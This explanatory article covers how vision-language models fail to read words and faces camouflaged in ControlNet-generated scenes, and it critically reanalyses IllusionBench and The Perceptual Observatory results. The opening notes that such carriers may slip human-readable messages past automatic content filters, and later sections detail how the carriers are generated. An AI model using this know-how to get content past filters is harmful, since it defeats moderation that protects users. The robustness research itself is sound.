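# Robustness of vision-language models to camouflaged text and faces

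## How text and faces are hidden in images, and how a model reads an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Current VLMs read printed words and match clear photographs well, but they do much worse when the word or face is restyled or worked into the layout of a generated scene, even if people can still recognize it. This gap shows where machine vision differs from human vision, and it may let messages that people can read get past automatic content filters.

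For example, a generated picture of a shopping street, 512 pixels on each side, can hide the word SUN. The street has no written signs, but its lit windows, pale awnings and patches of wet pavement together form three bright letters, each about 170 pixels wide. A person may notice only the street at first, then read the word after stepping back from the screen. A VLM asked to describe the picture will typically report shops, pedestrians and rain. If it is told that the picture contains a hidden word and asked to read it, it will often name something that belongs to the street, or some unrelated word. The finished picture is called the carrier image, and the word SUN is its hidden target. A hidden target can also be a face or a simple shape.

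### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs with published designs work in four stages. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into a grid of square patches, often 14 pixels on a side. A neural network called the visual encoder then turns each patch into a token, a long list of numbers. Over many layers, the encoder updates each token using information from the others, so the token for a lit window can come to carry information about the dark wall around it. Next, a projector converts the image tokens into the numerical format that the language model uses for words. Finally, the language model processes the image tokens and the user's question as one sequence and writes its answer.

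Vision-language models differ in how they process images. Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, describe the models they tested on hidden shapes. One of these, LLaVA-Next, joins a language model to the encoder of CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. In their set-up, the encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels and divides each into a grid of 24 by 24, or 576, patches. Qwen-VL-Chat takes images of 448 by 448 pixels and passes image information to its language model through a more complex connecting module. The developers of GPT-4o and Gemini have published no such details, so any account of where in those models a hidden word is lost is partly guesswork.

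A model can miss a hidden word at several points in this process. The encoder may never represent the large letters, the projector may discard them, or the language model may receive the information but still describe the more obvious street.

### Making the carrier

Most scene-based carriers come from diffusion models, mainly Stable Diffusion. To train such a model, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network dozens of times, guided by the user's prompt, removing part of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed grid of 64 by 64 cells, each representing a block of 8 by 8 pixels in the final picture. A prompt such as "a busy shopping street" determines what the picture shows, but the positions of light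 and dark areas are largely random.

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave users a hold on the placing as well. Their method, ControlNet, takes a second picture alongside the prompt. This control image can be an edge drawing, a depth map or a human pose; for camouflage it is the word, face or shape itself, for example SUN in white on black. Zhang and colleagues build the system in these steps:

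1. They freeze the weights of the trained generator, which protects what it has already learned.
2. They copy the part of the generator that analyses the picture, which in Stable Diffusion means 12 encoder blocks and one middle block. Only the copy goes on learning, together with the small layers that connect it.
3. A network of four layers shrinks the control image from 512 by 512 pixels to the generator's 64 by 64 grid, and the copy receives the result together with the noisy picture.
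4. The copy's 13 outputs pass through small connecting layers, and the system adds them to the matching features of the frozen generator, which go on into the decoder, the half that builds the picture.

The connecting layers are "zero convolutions", whose weights all start at zero, so at the first training step the copy adds nothing and the generator behaves exactly as before. The control image's influence grows during training. Zhang and colleagues also blanked half of the text prompts during training so that the copy had to learn to interpret control images without relying on text.

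For a single block, the computation is

$$y_c = \mathcal{F}(x;\Theta) + s\cdot \mathcal{Z}_2\big(\mathcal{F}(x + \mathcal{Z}_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the features entering the block, $\Theta$ for its frozen weights, $\Theta_c$ for the weights of the trainable copy, $c$ for the encoded control image, $\mathcal{Z}_1$ and $\mathcal{Z}_2$ for the zero convolutions, and $s$ for the conditioning strength. Zhang and colleagues' equation omits $s$, which amounts to setting $s = 1$. The factor comes from software used to run the method. *ControlNet*, a documentation page for a widely used Hugging Face library, defines it as a multiplier on ControlNet's outputs before the addition, with a default of 1.0.

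At $s = 0$ the image shows an ordinary street. As $s$ rises, bright parts of the scene increasingly line up with the bright letters, and dark parts with the dark background. At low values the word is only a faint, broad variation in brightness, while at high values anyone can read it and the street starts to look contorted. Conditioning strength is therefore the main control on difficulty in most of these experiments, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ControlTrace*, measured how steeply recognition depends on it. Values of $s$ are not directly comparable between ControlNets, because $s$ multiplies features whose size depends on how each copy was trained. The library also lets a user switch ControlNet on for only part of the denoising steps, so two carriers with the same $s$ can differ in how plainly they show the word.

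A second dial governs the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed running the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerating the difference. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{uc} + \beta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_{uc})$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the noise predicted with the prompt, $\epsilon_{uc}$ the noise predicted without it, and $\beta$ the guidance scale. At $\beta = 0$ the prompt has no effect. At $\beta = 1$ the system uses the prompted prediction as it stands, and above 1 it overshoots in the prompt's direction. (Ho and Salimans write the weight as $w$, which equals $\beta - 1$.) Raising $\beta$ ties the picture more closely to "shopping street", at a cost in variety and, at high values, in image quality. Both Hemmat and colleagues and Liu and colleagues left it at the common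 default of 7.5.

The effect of $\beta$ on the hidden word depends on which predictions use the control image. Zhang and colleagues note that it can enter both predictions or only the prompted one, $\epsilon_c$. If it enters both, the subtraction removes much of its contribution, so a higher $\beta$ mainly strengthens the street. If it enters only $\epsilon_c$, a higher $\beta$ strengthens both the word and the street.

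### Kinds of camouflage

A ControlNet carrier is one way to make a word or face hard to recognise. The experiments use five broad kinds of alteration, which differ in what they preserve of the target.

| Kind | What the maker does | What remains of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level perturbation | Blurs, compresses or adds noise to the image | The target stays in plain view, minus some fine detail |
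| Style change | Redraws the image in the colours and textures of another | The outline, if the redrawing keeps it |
| Blending into a scene | Arranges objects so that their layout follows a control image | The layout, with none of the original surface |
| Brightness modulation | Lightens or darkens broad areas of a scene | The layout, at low contrast |
| Overlay | Draws other letters or lines over the target | Nearly everything, among competing marks |

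Blending and brightness modulation often occur together. Liu and colleagues describe weakly conditioned carriers as scenes where the target remains as faint, large-scale differences in brightness. At higher strengths, ControlNet moves whole objects into position. A stylised illusion is a generated scene that keeps the layout of a word or face but completely replaces its appearance.

If an alteration has destroyed the information needed to read an image, a model's failure to read it is not evidence of a weakness in the model. Overlays remove very little information, and blur, heavy compression and noise seldom destroy enough to make a large printed word unreadable. Changing an image's style can destroy more than intended. According to Hemmat and colleagues, images in Stylized-ImageNet, an older and widely used set of restyled photographs, often lose the contrast between object and background,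 and people cannot recognise a substantial share of them.

Blended scenes mostly rearrange the hidden image's information rather than remove it. The best evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a small network to redraw the control image from the carrier alone and got drawings close to the originals. The layout must therefore still be in the pixels, although a trained network can also fill gaps from its experience of similar shapes. Layout is nearly all that matters for a word, since an S made of awnings can still be read as an S. Faces are harder to judge, because a hillside or a row of houses may keep the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which can be enough to show that there is a face, but lose the finer differences that tell one person from another. If a model cannot name the person, the picture may no longer contain enough detail to identify them, and only a test on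 people can settle whether it does.

### Spatial frequency, and why stepping back helps

In the street picture, the word and the scene occupy the same pixels but differ in scale. Spatial frequency measures this scale as the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. If the strokes of SUN are 35 pixels wide with gaps of the same width, the pattern repeats every 70 pixels, or about seven times across 512 pixels. Brickwork that repeats every 8 pixels goes through 64 cycles. The word is at low frequencies, and most of the detail that makes the scene recognizable as a street is at higher ones.

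The human eye cannot resolve detail below a certain size. Stepping back shrinks the whole picture on the retina, so the bricks become too small to see while the letters remain legible. Squinting has a similar effect because it blurs fine detail. Hybrid images exploit this by combining the coarse part of one picture with the fine part of another. In 2006, Aude Oliva, Antonio Torralba and Philippe Schyns showed that what people perceive in these images changes with viewing distance.

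Each of the 300 images in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) contains one phrase in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading, superimposed letter by letter. At 512 by 512 pixels, the ten human participants transcribed 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones without error. At 64 by 64 pixels, they could read none of the outlined phrases but transcribed 98.7% of the shaded ones correctly. Shrinking the images had removed the high spatial frequencies, which carry the outlines, and kept the low ones, which carry the shading. The VLMs tested could read the shaded phrases only in the small version, which suggests that models need the fine detail removed before they can read the shading.

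A blurred or shrunken copy is a low-pass view. If the street picture is shrunk to 40 pixels across, it can hold at most 20 cycles, since each cycle needs one light and one dark pixel. The brickwork is finer than that, so it averages out to an even tone. The strokes of the letters, at seven cycles, remain, each a little under three pixels wide.

One possible reason shrinking the image might help a VLM is that each letter then covers fewer patches. A letter 170 pixels wide spans about twelve 14-pixel patches, so nearly 150 patches cover the whole letter. Each shows a piece of wall or window that looks nothing like a letter, and the encoder has to assemble the S from how brightness varies across them. In the 40-pixel copy, the same letter is about 13 pixels wide and fits inside a single patch.

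But many encoders accept only one input size and enlarge anything smaller. An encoder that works at 336 pixels scales the 512-pixel original down and the 40-pixel copy up, and in both cases the letter ends up about 112 pixels wide, or eight patches. Shrinking therefore only blurs the image for such an encoder, and any benefit must come from the loss of the competing texture. Other encoders adapt to the size of the image. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-VL, the 40-pixel view cut the average input from 384 tokens to 85, prompt included, so the model received a blurrier image and far fewer tokens. A gain from shrinking therefore does not by itself show whether the blur or the shorter input caused it.

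### What a test asks for, and what guessing earns

Experiments on camouflaged images test matching, locating and naming. In matching, the model decides whether two images show the same word or person, or picks the option that corresponds to a reference. In locating, it finds where the target is in the image. In naming, it identifies the target, either from a list of options or without one, which is called open-ended recognition. Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A model might match two pictures of a politician by the shape of the hairline but be unable to say who it is, or name a hidden word but be unable to point to its first letter.

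The tasks also differ in chance level, the average score from blind guessing. With $k$ equally likely options, chance is $1/k$, so it is 50% for a same-or-different question with equal numbers of each and 25% for a question with four choices. In open-ended recognition it is close to zero. A score of 40% is therefore below chance on the same-or-different question but well above chance in open-ended recognition.

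The difficulty of a multiple-choice question also depends on its wrong options. A distractor is a wrong option chosen because it resembles the right one, as SIN or RUN resembles SUN. A question with good distractors is much harder than one with random words, even when the chance level is the same. Many prompts tell the model that something is hidden and ask what it is, which invites an answer whether or not the model has detected anything. Measuring how often a model makes a false report, naming a target that does not exist, requires images with no hidden content.

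### From texture bias to IllusionBench

Concern about what image models rely on predates VLMs. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied mainly on texture, whereas people rely on shape. In the standard test, researchers gave an object of one class the surface texture of something else and recorded whether the classifier followed the shape or the texture. Later encoders such as CLIP, trained on very large sets of captioned pictures, relied more on shape, and the problem seemed to be shrinking.

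Hemmat and colleagues doubted that the older tests could show this, because those tests damaged outlines and spread a single texture over the whole image, which no natural scene does. In 2024 they built a replacement, IllusionBench, in which the elements of a coherent scene form the shape. They made each picture by giving a public tool based on Stable Diffusion and ControlNet a black-and-white silhouette and a one-word prompt naming one of 11 scenes, such as "city" or "museum". One set of images used 48 silhouettes from 16 everyday classes of object, a second 39 logos from 21 brands, and a third 456 icons sorted into six broad categories such as "animal". They combined every silhouette with every scene, using 13 conditioning strengths from 0.75 to 1.60 for objects and logos and four strengths for icons. This produced 6,864 object images, 5,577 logo images and 20,064 icon images.

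Volunteers identified 95.6% of the sampled object images, 97.2% of the logos and 96.8% of the icons. The paper reports 60 volunteers in its main text but 106 in its appendix, which also assigns 35 to each of the three sets, consistent with the larger figure. Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the models' scores, because the volunteers first saw worked examples and passed a short practice test. The scores are good evidence that people can see the shapes, but weaker evidence of the exact size of the gap between people and models.

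The models were told that parts of the background formed a shape, and had to choose one word from a list of all the shape and scene names. Hemmat and colleagues counted only silhouettes that a model could identify in plain black and white, so it couldn't have failed because it didn't know the shape. Most models still named the right shape in only 10 to 30% of images, and GPT-4o did best on all three sets. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene. Every model scored above 30% on the older Stylized-ImageNet.

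The object list had 27 names, so blind guessing would score 3.7%, or about 6% for a model that can separate the shape names from the rest. Scores of 10 to 30% on objects are therefore low but above chance. Icons had only six categories, so random guessing would score 17%, and icon scores at the lower end of the range are no evidence of recognition.

Showing the models a few solved examples first did not help much. LLaVA-Next reached 98% or more when its single example contained the same shape as the test image, but only because it copied the example's label.

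Hemmat and colleagues also trained CLIP by itself on object images from five scenes and tested it on six others with new silhouettes, where chance accuracy was about 6%. Training only a simple linear classifier on the unchanged encoder's output gave at most 22.4% accuracy, while retraining the whole encoder gave 73.0%. The ready-made encoder evidently passes on little shape information in an easily usable form, but its design is not the obstacle, because the same network could learn the task. Many VLMs take their image tokens from an encoder of this type, so a good part of their failure probably happens before the language model begins. One test scene, "museum", was much easier than the rest even without any training, because the generator sometimes turned the silhouette into a sculpture, which left it hardly camouflaged.

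IllusionBench hid silhouettes, logos and icons in images. Later experiments used the same method, with a control image, a scene prompt and adjustable strength, but hid written words and portraits instead of silhouettes.

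## The Perceptual Observatory: words and celebrity faces in thirty altered versions

Developers usually release a VLM in several sizes, attaching progressively larger language models to much the same visual encoder. If the larger versions answer more questions about pictures correctly, the improvement may come entirely from the language model being better at guessing from general knowledge. In *The Perceptual Observatory*, Anvekar, Bardoliya and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the visual part by itself. They gave eight open models tasks that need hardly any knowledge, such as picking out an altered copy of a photograph, and ran two of the models a second time in a "thinking" mode.

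The altered copies include stylised illusions of words and faces. Anvekar and colleagues generated these images themselves, so no model could have learned about them in advance. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) points out that with famous optical illusions, by contrast, a model may know what people report without processing the picture the way they do.

### The images

The CELEB set contains 1,000 photographs of celebrities, with boxes marking the eyes, nose and mouth. Face-analysis software drew the boxes, and two authors checked a tenth of the photographs by hand. The WORD set comes from a program that draws words of two to ten letters in various fonts, capitalisations and positions, either level or tilted by 45 degrees. Its vocabulary of about 267,000 words covers 21 subjects, from food and cities to politics and abuse. The program can produce more than a million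 different images, of which the benchmark uses 1,000.

Anvekar and colleagues made 15 pixel-level versions and 15 stylised illusions of every original. With the original itself that is 31 images per item, or 62,000 in all. The pixel-level operations are:

| Type | Operations and settings |
|---|---|
| Blur | Gaussian blur (11-pixel window), median filter (21-pixel window), motion blur (7 pixels), zoom blur (5 to 7%), glass blur (shifts of up to 2 pixels) |
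| Noise | Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.05 to 0.1), simulated camera noise (intensity 0.1 to 0.5), multiplicative noise (factors of 0.9 to 1.1), salt-and-pepper noise (0.01 to 0.1% of pixels) |
| Colour and tone | Colour shift (up to 20 levels), chromatic aberration (up to 0.2), gamma change (0.8 to 1.4), reduction to 4 bits per colour channel |
| Other | JPEG compression (quality 20 to 50), sharpening (0.3 to 0.5) |

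Most of these alterations are mild. The prompts describe the images as 1,024 pixels on a side, so the Gaussian blur mixes pixels across about 1% of the width, and the salt-and-pepper noise changes at most about 1,000 pixels out of a million. The results therefore show how models cope with slight damage, but not the point at which stronger blur or noise would begin to hurt performance.

For the illusions, Anvekar and colleagues used Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, following the method of IllusionBench. The supplement to the conference version, *The Perceptual Observatory* (2026), lists twelve scenes, twelve styles and twelve kinds of lighting, and each prompt combines one of each:

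- The scenes are museum, rainy alleyway, forest, desert dune, medieval village, ocean, sunset beach, cozy cottage, mountain range, overgrown ruins, starry night and cloudy.
- The styles are cinematic, gothic, fantasy art, vintage photo, minimalist, surrealism, bioluminescent, origami, dystopian, abstract, painting and pixel art.
- The lighting and colour entries are dust motes, neon glow, golden hour, pastel hues, stark shadows, electric blue, crystal refraction, venetian blinds, hearth fire, volumetric rays, smudged grays and pink cyan.

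These lists allow 1,728 combinations, and some probably hide a target much better than others. For instance, a museum prompt could easily turn a hidden face into a marble bust, as museum prompts produced sculptures in IllusionBench. Anvekar and colleagues give no results by scene or style.

The Perceptual Observatory set the conditioning strength to 1.2 for words and 3.0 for faces, with guidance scales of 10.5 and 7.5 respectively. IllusionBench never used a conditioning strength above 1.60. Faces may well need the higher setting, since small differences in shape distinguish one person from another. But the words and faces are then not equally hidden, so any comparison between them also compares two levels of camouflage. In the matching task, people did slightly better with the face illusions than with the word illusions, as one would expect if the faces were easier to see.

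### The three tasks

Suppose the original is the word SUN, and one of its illusions shows a rainy, neon-lit alleyway whose bright areas form the letters. Each task begins with a reference picture, which Anvekar and colleagues call the support image.

1. In image matching, the model receives the clean picture of SUN and four candidates. One is the alleyway. Two are distractors that differ from the right word by one character, such as SIN and SUNS, and the fourth is a celebrity's face. For a face, the distractors are the faces most similar to it according to CLIP, and the fourth candidate is a word.
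2. In the grid pointing game, the model receives the alleyway first, then a collage of four pictures in a 2 by 2 grid. It must say which cell holds the clean SUN that the alleyway came from. Every item appears once in each of the four cells.
3. In attribute localization, the model must give the coordinates of a box around the word, or of four boxes around the eyes, nose and mouth, in the altered picture. In the guided version the prompt supplies all the correct boxes for the clean picture. In the semi-guided version it supplies one facial box, or only the top-left corner of the word's box.

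None of these tasks tests open-ended recognition. In the matching task, the prompt states the word in plain text, so the model only has to find the candidate that contains it. A model that fails at this would presumably find it even harder to read the word unprompted.

Matching and pointing are scored by accuracy. For boxes the score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the model's box and the correct box share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 100% for a perfect box and zero for boxes that don't touch. Anvekar and colleagues derive four further measures:

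$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{clean}) - \text{Acc}(\text{altered})$$

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{position}} = \max_\ell \text{Acc}_\ell - \min_\ell \text{Acc}_\ell$$

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{gender}} = Z_{\text{men}} - Z_{\text{women}}$$

$$\text{TR} = \frac{\text{mean IoU}(\text{altered})}{\text{mean IoU}(\text{clean})}$$

The accuracy drop $\Delta$ measures how much accuracy a model loses under an alteration. The position gap compares a model's best and worst grid cells, where $\ell$ is the cell. In the gender gap, $Z$ is accuracy or IoU, depending on the task. Transfer retention (TR) is the share of the clean locating score that a model keeps after the alteration when the prompt supplies every box.

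### Matching: small losses from noise, large losses from illusions

These are the matching scores in per cent, rounded to one decimal place. Blind guessing among four candidates earns 25%.

| Model | Faces, clean | Faces, pixel-level | Faces, illusion | Words, clean | Words, pixel-level | Words, illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.7 | 29.6 | 22.6 | 21.0 | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2 | 80.5 | 10.0 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 19.3 |
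| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 51.5 | 65.1 | 31.6 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 36.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.8 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 27.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.4 | 68.0 | 32.3 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.2 | 84.4 | 43.2 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 | 13.0 | 19.1 | 26.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking | 4.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 27.7 | 40.7 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 37.9 | 26.7 |
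| InternVL3.5-14B, thinking | 27.7 | 35.8 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 89.1 | 100 | 100 | 83.9 |

The number after each model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters. Pixel-level changes never lowered a model's score by more than about four points, and several scores went up. The better models lost most of their performance on the illusions.

Gemma-3-27B had the best clean scores, so its losses are the easiest to interpret. Its accuracy fell from 78.21 to 43.16% on faces and from 96.00 to 32.13% on words. Some of those correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, its score is $s = k + 0.25(1-k)$, which gives

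$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

$k$ falls from 70.9% to 24.2% for faces and from 94.7% to 9.5% for words, so the model keeps about a third of its ability on faces and a tenth on words. With the same correction, people score 85.5% on face illusions and 78.5% on word illusions.

Even 9.5% may overstate how well Gemma-3-27B reads hidden words. One of the four candidates in each word question is a face, and a model that can rule it out would score 33.3% on average by guessing among the other three. Gemma-3-27B's 32.13% on word illusions is slightly below that, so it could have earned this score without making out a single hidden letter. Its 43.16% on faces is still about ten points above what such guessing would give.

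These figures conflict with Anvekar and colleagues' summary that accuracy on the word tasks is close to its maximum on ordinary images and holds under the illusions, while accuracy on the face tasks falls sharply. Their conference poster also states that words "degrade less than CELEB". In matching, words and faces have almost the same average accuracy. Across the eight models in their ordinary mode, it falls from 46.0% on clean images to 27.4% on illusions for faces, and from 48.0% to 28.2% for words. In the pointing game, words lose less than faces, but only because they start lower, and both end at about 36%. Words hold up clearly better than faces in the guided locating task.

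The human scores also differ between the paper's text and its table. Anvekar and colleagues write that annotators exceeded 95% across all conditions, but on illusions their table gives 89.1% for faces and 83.9% for words in matching, and 87.6% and 80.0% in pointing. So people also missed about a sixth of the camouflaged words when matching and a fifth when pointing. IllusionBench's volunteers did better, but they chose between shapes that differ more than SUN and SIN do. The human baseline here comes from two annotators who worked on 100 samples from each set and agreed 94.5% of the time. That is enough to show that people do far better than the models, but two people are too few to show much about how well people in general would do.

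### Why some models fail on clean pictures

The low scores on clean images are surprising. By Anvekar and colleagues' definitions, the correct candidate in the clean condition is the unaltered original, which is also the support image. So the model only has to find an exact copy among four pictures, yet Gemma-3-4B did no better than chance.

The models appear to have seen only about a tenth of the 1,000 originals in each set, although Anvekar and colleagues don't say so. Every clean matching score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, out of 101 for faces and 100 for words, and the clean pointing scores all fit 400 questions, or 100 items in four positions. With 100 questions, random guessing will usually produce a score between about 17 and 33%. Gemma-3-4B falls in this range on both sets, as do Qwen2.5-VL-3B on words and both InternVL3.5 models on faces. Their illusion scores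 on those sets can't show how much camouflage hurts, because these models did not measurably beat chance on the clean versions.

Poor vision is unlikely to explain the low matching scores on clean faces, because some of the same models did well at the pointing game. InternVL3.5-14B matched only 27.7% of clean faces but pointed to the right one 98.5% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B scored 18.8% on matching and 81.8% on pointing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 51.5% and 98.3%. On clean images, both tasks require finding a copy of the support image. The main difference is that matching presents five separate pictures, which the model has to keep apart and link to the letters A to D, while pointing presents two. These models probably mix up the pictures. If so, a low matching score on an illusion could come from the same confusion as well as from poor vision.

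Qwen2.5-VL-7B matched 78.2% of clean faces and 80.5% of faces with pixel-level changes, but only 10.0% of face illusions. Guessing would have given it 25%, so this result needs a different explanation. The model must have either systematically chosen wrong options or often given no usable answer.

One possible reason is that the wrong options were clean photographs. Anvekar and colleagues describe the right candidate as a perturbed version of the original, but they describe the distractors only as near neighbours and don't state whether they altered those too. If they didn't, a face illusion question shows the model a clear photograph of one person and has it choose between clear photographs of two similar people and a landscape that hides the first person's face. A model that goes by surface appearance will choose one of the similar people nearly every time and score close to zero. If the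 distractors were illusions too, it's hard to see why a model would avoid the right candidate.

Clean distractors would also help explain why pixel-level changes raised some scores. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemma-3-12B and InternVL3.5-14B scored 12 to 14 points higher on slightly damaged faces than on exact copies. According to the prompt, one candidate was generated from the support image and may be perturbed, so if only one of the four is blurred or noisy, a model can identify it by the damage. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and with about 100 clean questions, some of the rise may be luck. Publishing the exact candidate sets, or repeating the test with every candidate altered in the same way, would show whether the explanation is right.

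### Pointing, position and gender

The pointing game avoids part of this problem, because the model starts from the altered picture and looks for its clean source. Illusions still lowered accuracy sharply. Across the eight models in ordinary mode, average accuracy on faces was 71.2% with clean support images, 70.9% with pixel-level changes and 35.9% with illusions. On words it was 56.9%, 57.0% and 36.0%. Again, the prompt specifies whether to look for a face or for characters, so a model that rules out the picture of the wrong kind and guesses among the rest would average 33.3%. InternVL3.5-14B in thinking mode had the best results on illusions, well above that level, with 51.2% on faces and 49.4% on words.

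Many models favoured certain cells. Anvekar and colleagues report position gaps of roughly 50 to 90 points in models of all sizes. Qwen2.5-VL-3B seems to be an extreme case, scoring 25.00% on clean faces, 24.95% with pixel-level changes and 24.98% with illusions. Since every item appears once in each cell, a model that always picks the same cell scores exactly 25%, while random guessing would vary more. The model's answers therefore probably depended very little on the pictures.

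A small position gap can result from low accuracy. InternVL3.5-8B in thinking mode had the smallest gap on words, but its accuracy on them was only 6.25%. At that average, the gap could not exceed 25 points even if all the model's correct answers were in one cell. The measure is informative only for models that answer a fair share of the questions correctly.

Anvekar and colleagues also found differences between male and female faces. In the pointing game, Gemma-3-12B's position gap was small for men but among the worst for women. In semi-guided locating, most models showed a gender gap, which for the mouth alone was especially large in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Gemma-3-12B. They present these results only in plots, without margins of error. If about 100 faces were tested, half of them women's, a difference of up to 20 points in matching accuracy could arise by chance. The pattern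 is worth testing in a larger study that also covers skin tone, which they left out.

### Locating: copying the answer, or declining to give one

The guided locating figures below are mean IoU in per cent, except transfer retention, which is the illusion score for faces divided by the clean score.

| Model | Faces, clean | Faces, illusion | Transfer retention, faces | Words, illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
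| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.6 | 85.3 | 0.94 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.7 | 16.5 | 0.17 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100.0 | 39.7 | 0.40 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8 | 61.9 | 0.62 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.5 | 51.9 | 0.52 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.6 | 25.9 | 0.26 | 80.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 100.0 | 66.8 | 0.67 | 99.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, thinking | 97.0 | 17.8 | 0.18 | 47.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 1.06 | 95.4 |
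| InternVL3.5-14B, thinking | 85.0 | 11.2 | 0.13 | 92.9 |
| People | 95.7 | 81.9 | 0.86 | 100.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which could barely match a clean face, located hidden eyes and mouths better than people did. This makes sense given the prompt, which lists the correct coordinates for the clean picture. An illusion keeps the layout of its original, so the same coordinates are correct for it too, and a model can score almost 100% by copying them without using the image. Scores of 99% or more on clean pictures probably come from copying, since boxes drawn from the image would rarely fit so exactly.

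The prompt also includes an instruction to list only the features the model can detect, and to return an empty list if it can't locate any with confidence. Anvekar and colleagues don't report how often that happened. A model that looked for the face and returned an empty list when it couldn't find it would presumably score zero, while one that ignored the picture and copied the boxes would score close to 100%. Part of the fall in the larger models' scores may therefore be due to empty lists. This is an inference, but it fits the pattern within the Gemma 3 family, where the largest model has the lowest score on face illusions. It would also fit the drop from 52.3% to 11.2% when InternVL3.5-14B switches to thinking mode, if longer reasoning makes the model more likely to return an empty list when it can't find a face.

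The score thus combines at least three behaviours: finding the hidden features, copying the boxes and declining to answer. Counting empty answers would separate declining from the other two. To detect copying, one could move or mirror the hidden face so that the supplied coordinates no longer apply.

In semi-guided locating, a model gets the box around the nose and has to work out where the eyes and mouth are, so it has less to copy. All the models did poorly, and none came close to scoring high on both pixel-level versions and illusions. Success wouldn't prove that a model had found the face, because typical facial proportions would help it even if the face were invisible.

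### Does a bigger language model help?

Anvekar and colleagues attribute most of the gains from size to the language model, arguing that the visual encoder stays fixed within each family. This is true only of Gemma 3, one of the three families. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4B, 12B and 27B models share one encoder with 400 million parameters, which Google kept frozen during training. All three models therefore receive the same visual features from a given picture, so any difference between their scores must arise after the encoder.

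For clean words, matching accuracy in this family rises with model size, from 23.0 to 66.0 to 96.0%, but for word illusions it rises only from 29.2 to 30.5 to 32.1%. The encoder's output may not contain the camouflaged letters in a usable form, or even the largest language model may not have learned to use it. Accuracy on face illusions rises more, from 25.7 to 32.3 to 43.2%. Since all three models use the same encoder, the smaller ones probably received some information about the hidden faces that they could not use.

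This argument doesn't work for the other two families. In the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the 3B, 7B and 72B models have encoders of the same design, but one training stage adjusted the encoder and language model together, so the encoder weights can differ between sizes. In *InternVL3.5*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started the 8B and 14B models from the same encoder and then trained all parameters jointly. Both families still did badly on the illusions, which weakens Anvekar and colleagues' proposal to fix the problem by training the encoder and language model together. Training on camouflaged images might still help, as it did when Hemmat and colleagues retrained CLIP.

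A larger encoder might also help, but the experiment didn't include one. The two InternVL3.5 models tested both have encoders of about 300 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also released a 38-billion-parameter model with a 5.5-billion-parameter encoder, and a 31-billion-parameter model with the small encoder. Comparing those two would give a first idea of how much encoder size matters, although their language models also differ in design.

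The design of the encoder could matter more than its size. In Qwen2.5-VL, 28 of the encoder's 32 layers let a patch exchange information only with others in the same window, which is at most 112 pixels wide. A face that fills a 1,024-pixel picture spans about nine such windows, so only the four remaining layers can combine its parts. This may make large hidden shapes harder to find. The windows can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma 3's encoder processes the whole picture at 896 by 896 pixels without them, and the Gemma models also lost most of their accuracy.

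Anvekar and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't grow steadily with model size, citing Gemma-3-12B as more brittle than Gemma-3-4B. In the matching task, this difference is an artefact of measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy. On faces, the 12B model fell by 23.1 points, from 55.4% to 32.3%, while the 4B model stayed at about 25%. The 4B model is more robust by this measure only because it was already at chance, and the 12B model still got more illusions right. Their broader conclusion does hold in the Qwen family, where the 7B model did worse than the 3B model on both face and word illusions.

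### Thinking mode

InternVL3.5 can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Reasoning first lowered all 18 scores that Anvekar and colleagues report for the 8B model, on both clean and altered images. Results for the 14B model were mixed. With illusions, pointing improved from 47.1 to 51.2% on faces and from 43.6 to 49.4% on words, while matching hardly changed. On clean words, pointing fell from 71.3 to 44.0%.

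This doesn't agree well with the paper's summary that thinking improves performance on clean images. The only large gain on clean images is in guided locating of faces, where the 14B model rose from 49.4% to 85.0%, and that is the task in which a model can copy the answer.

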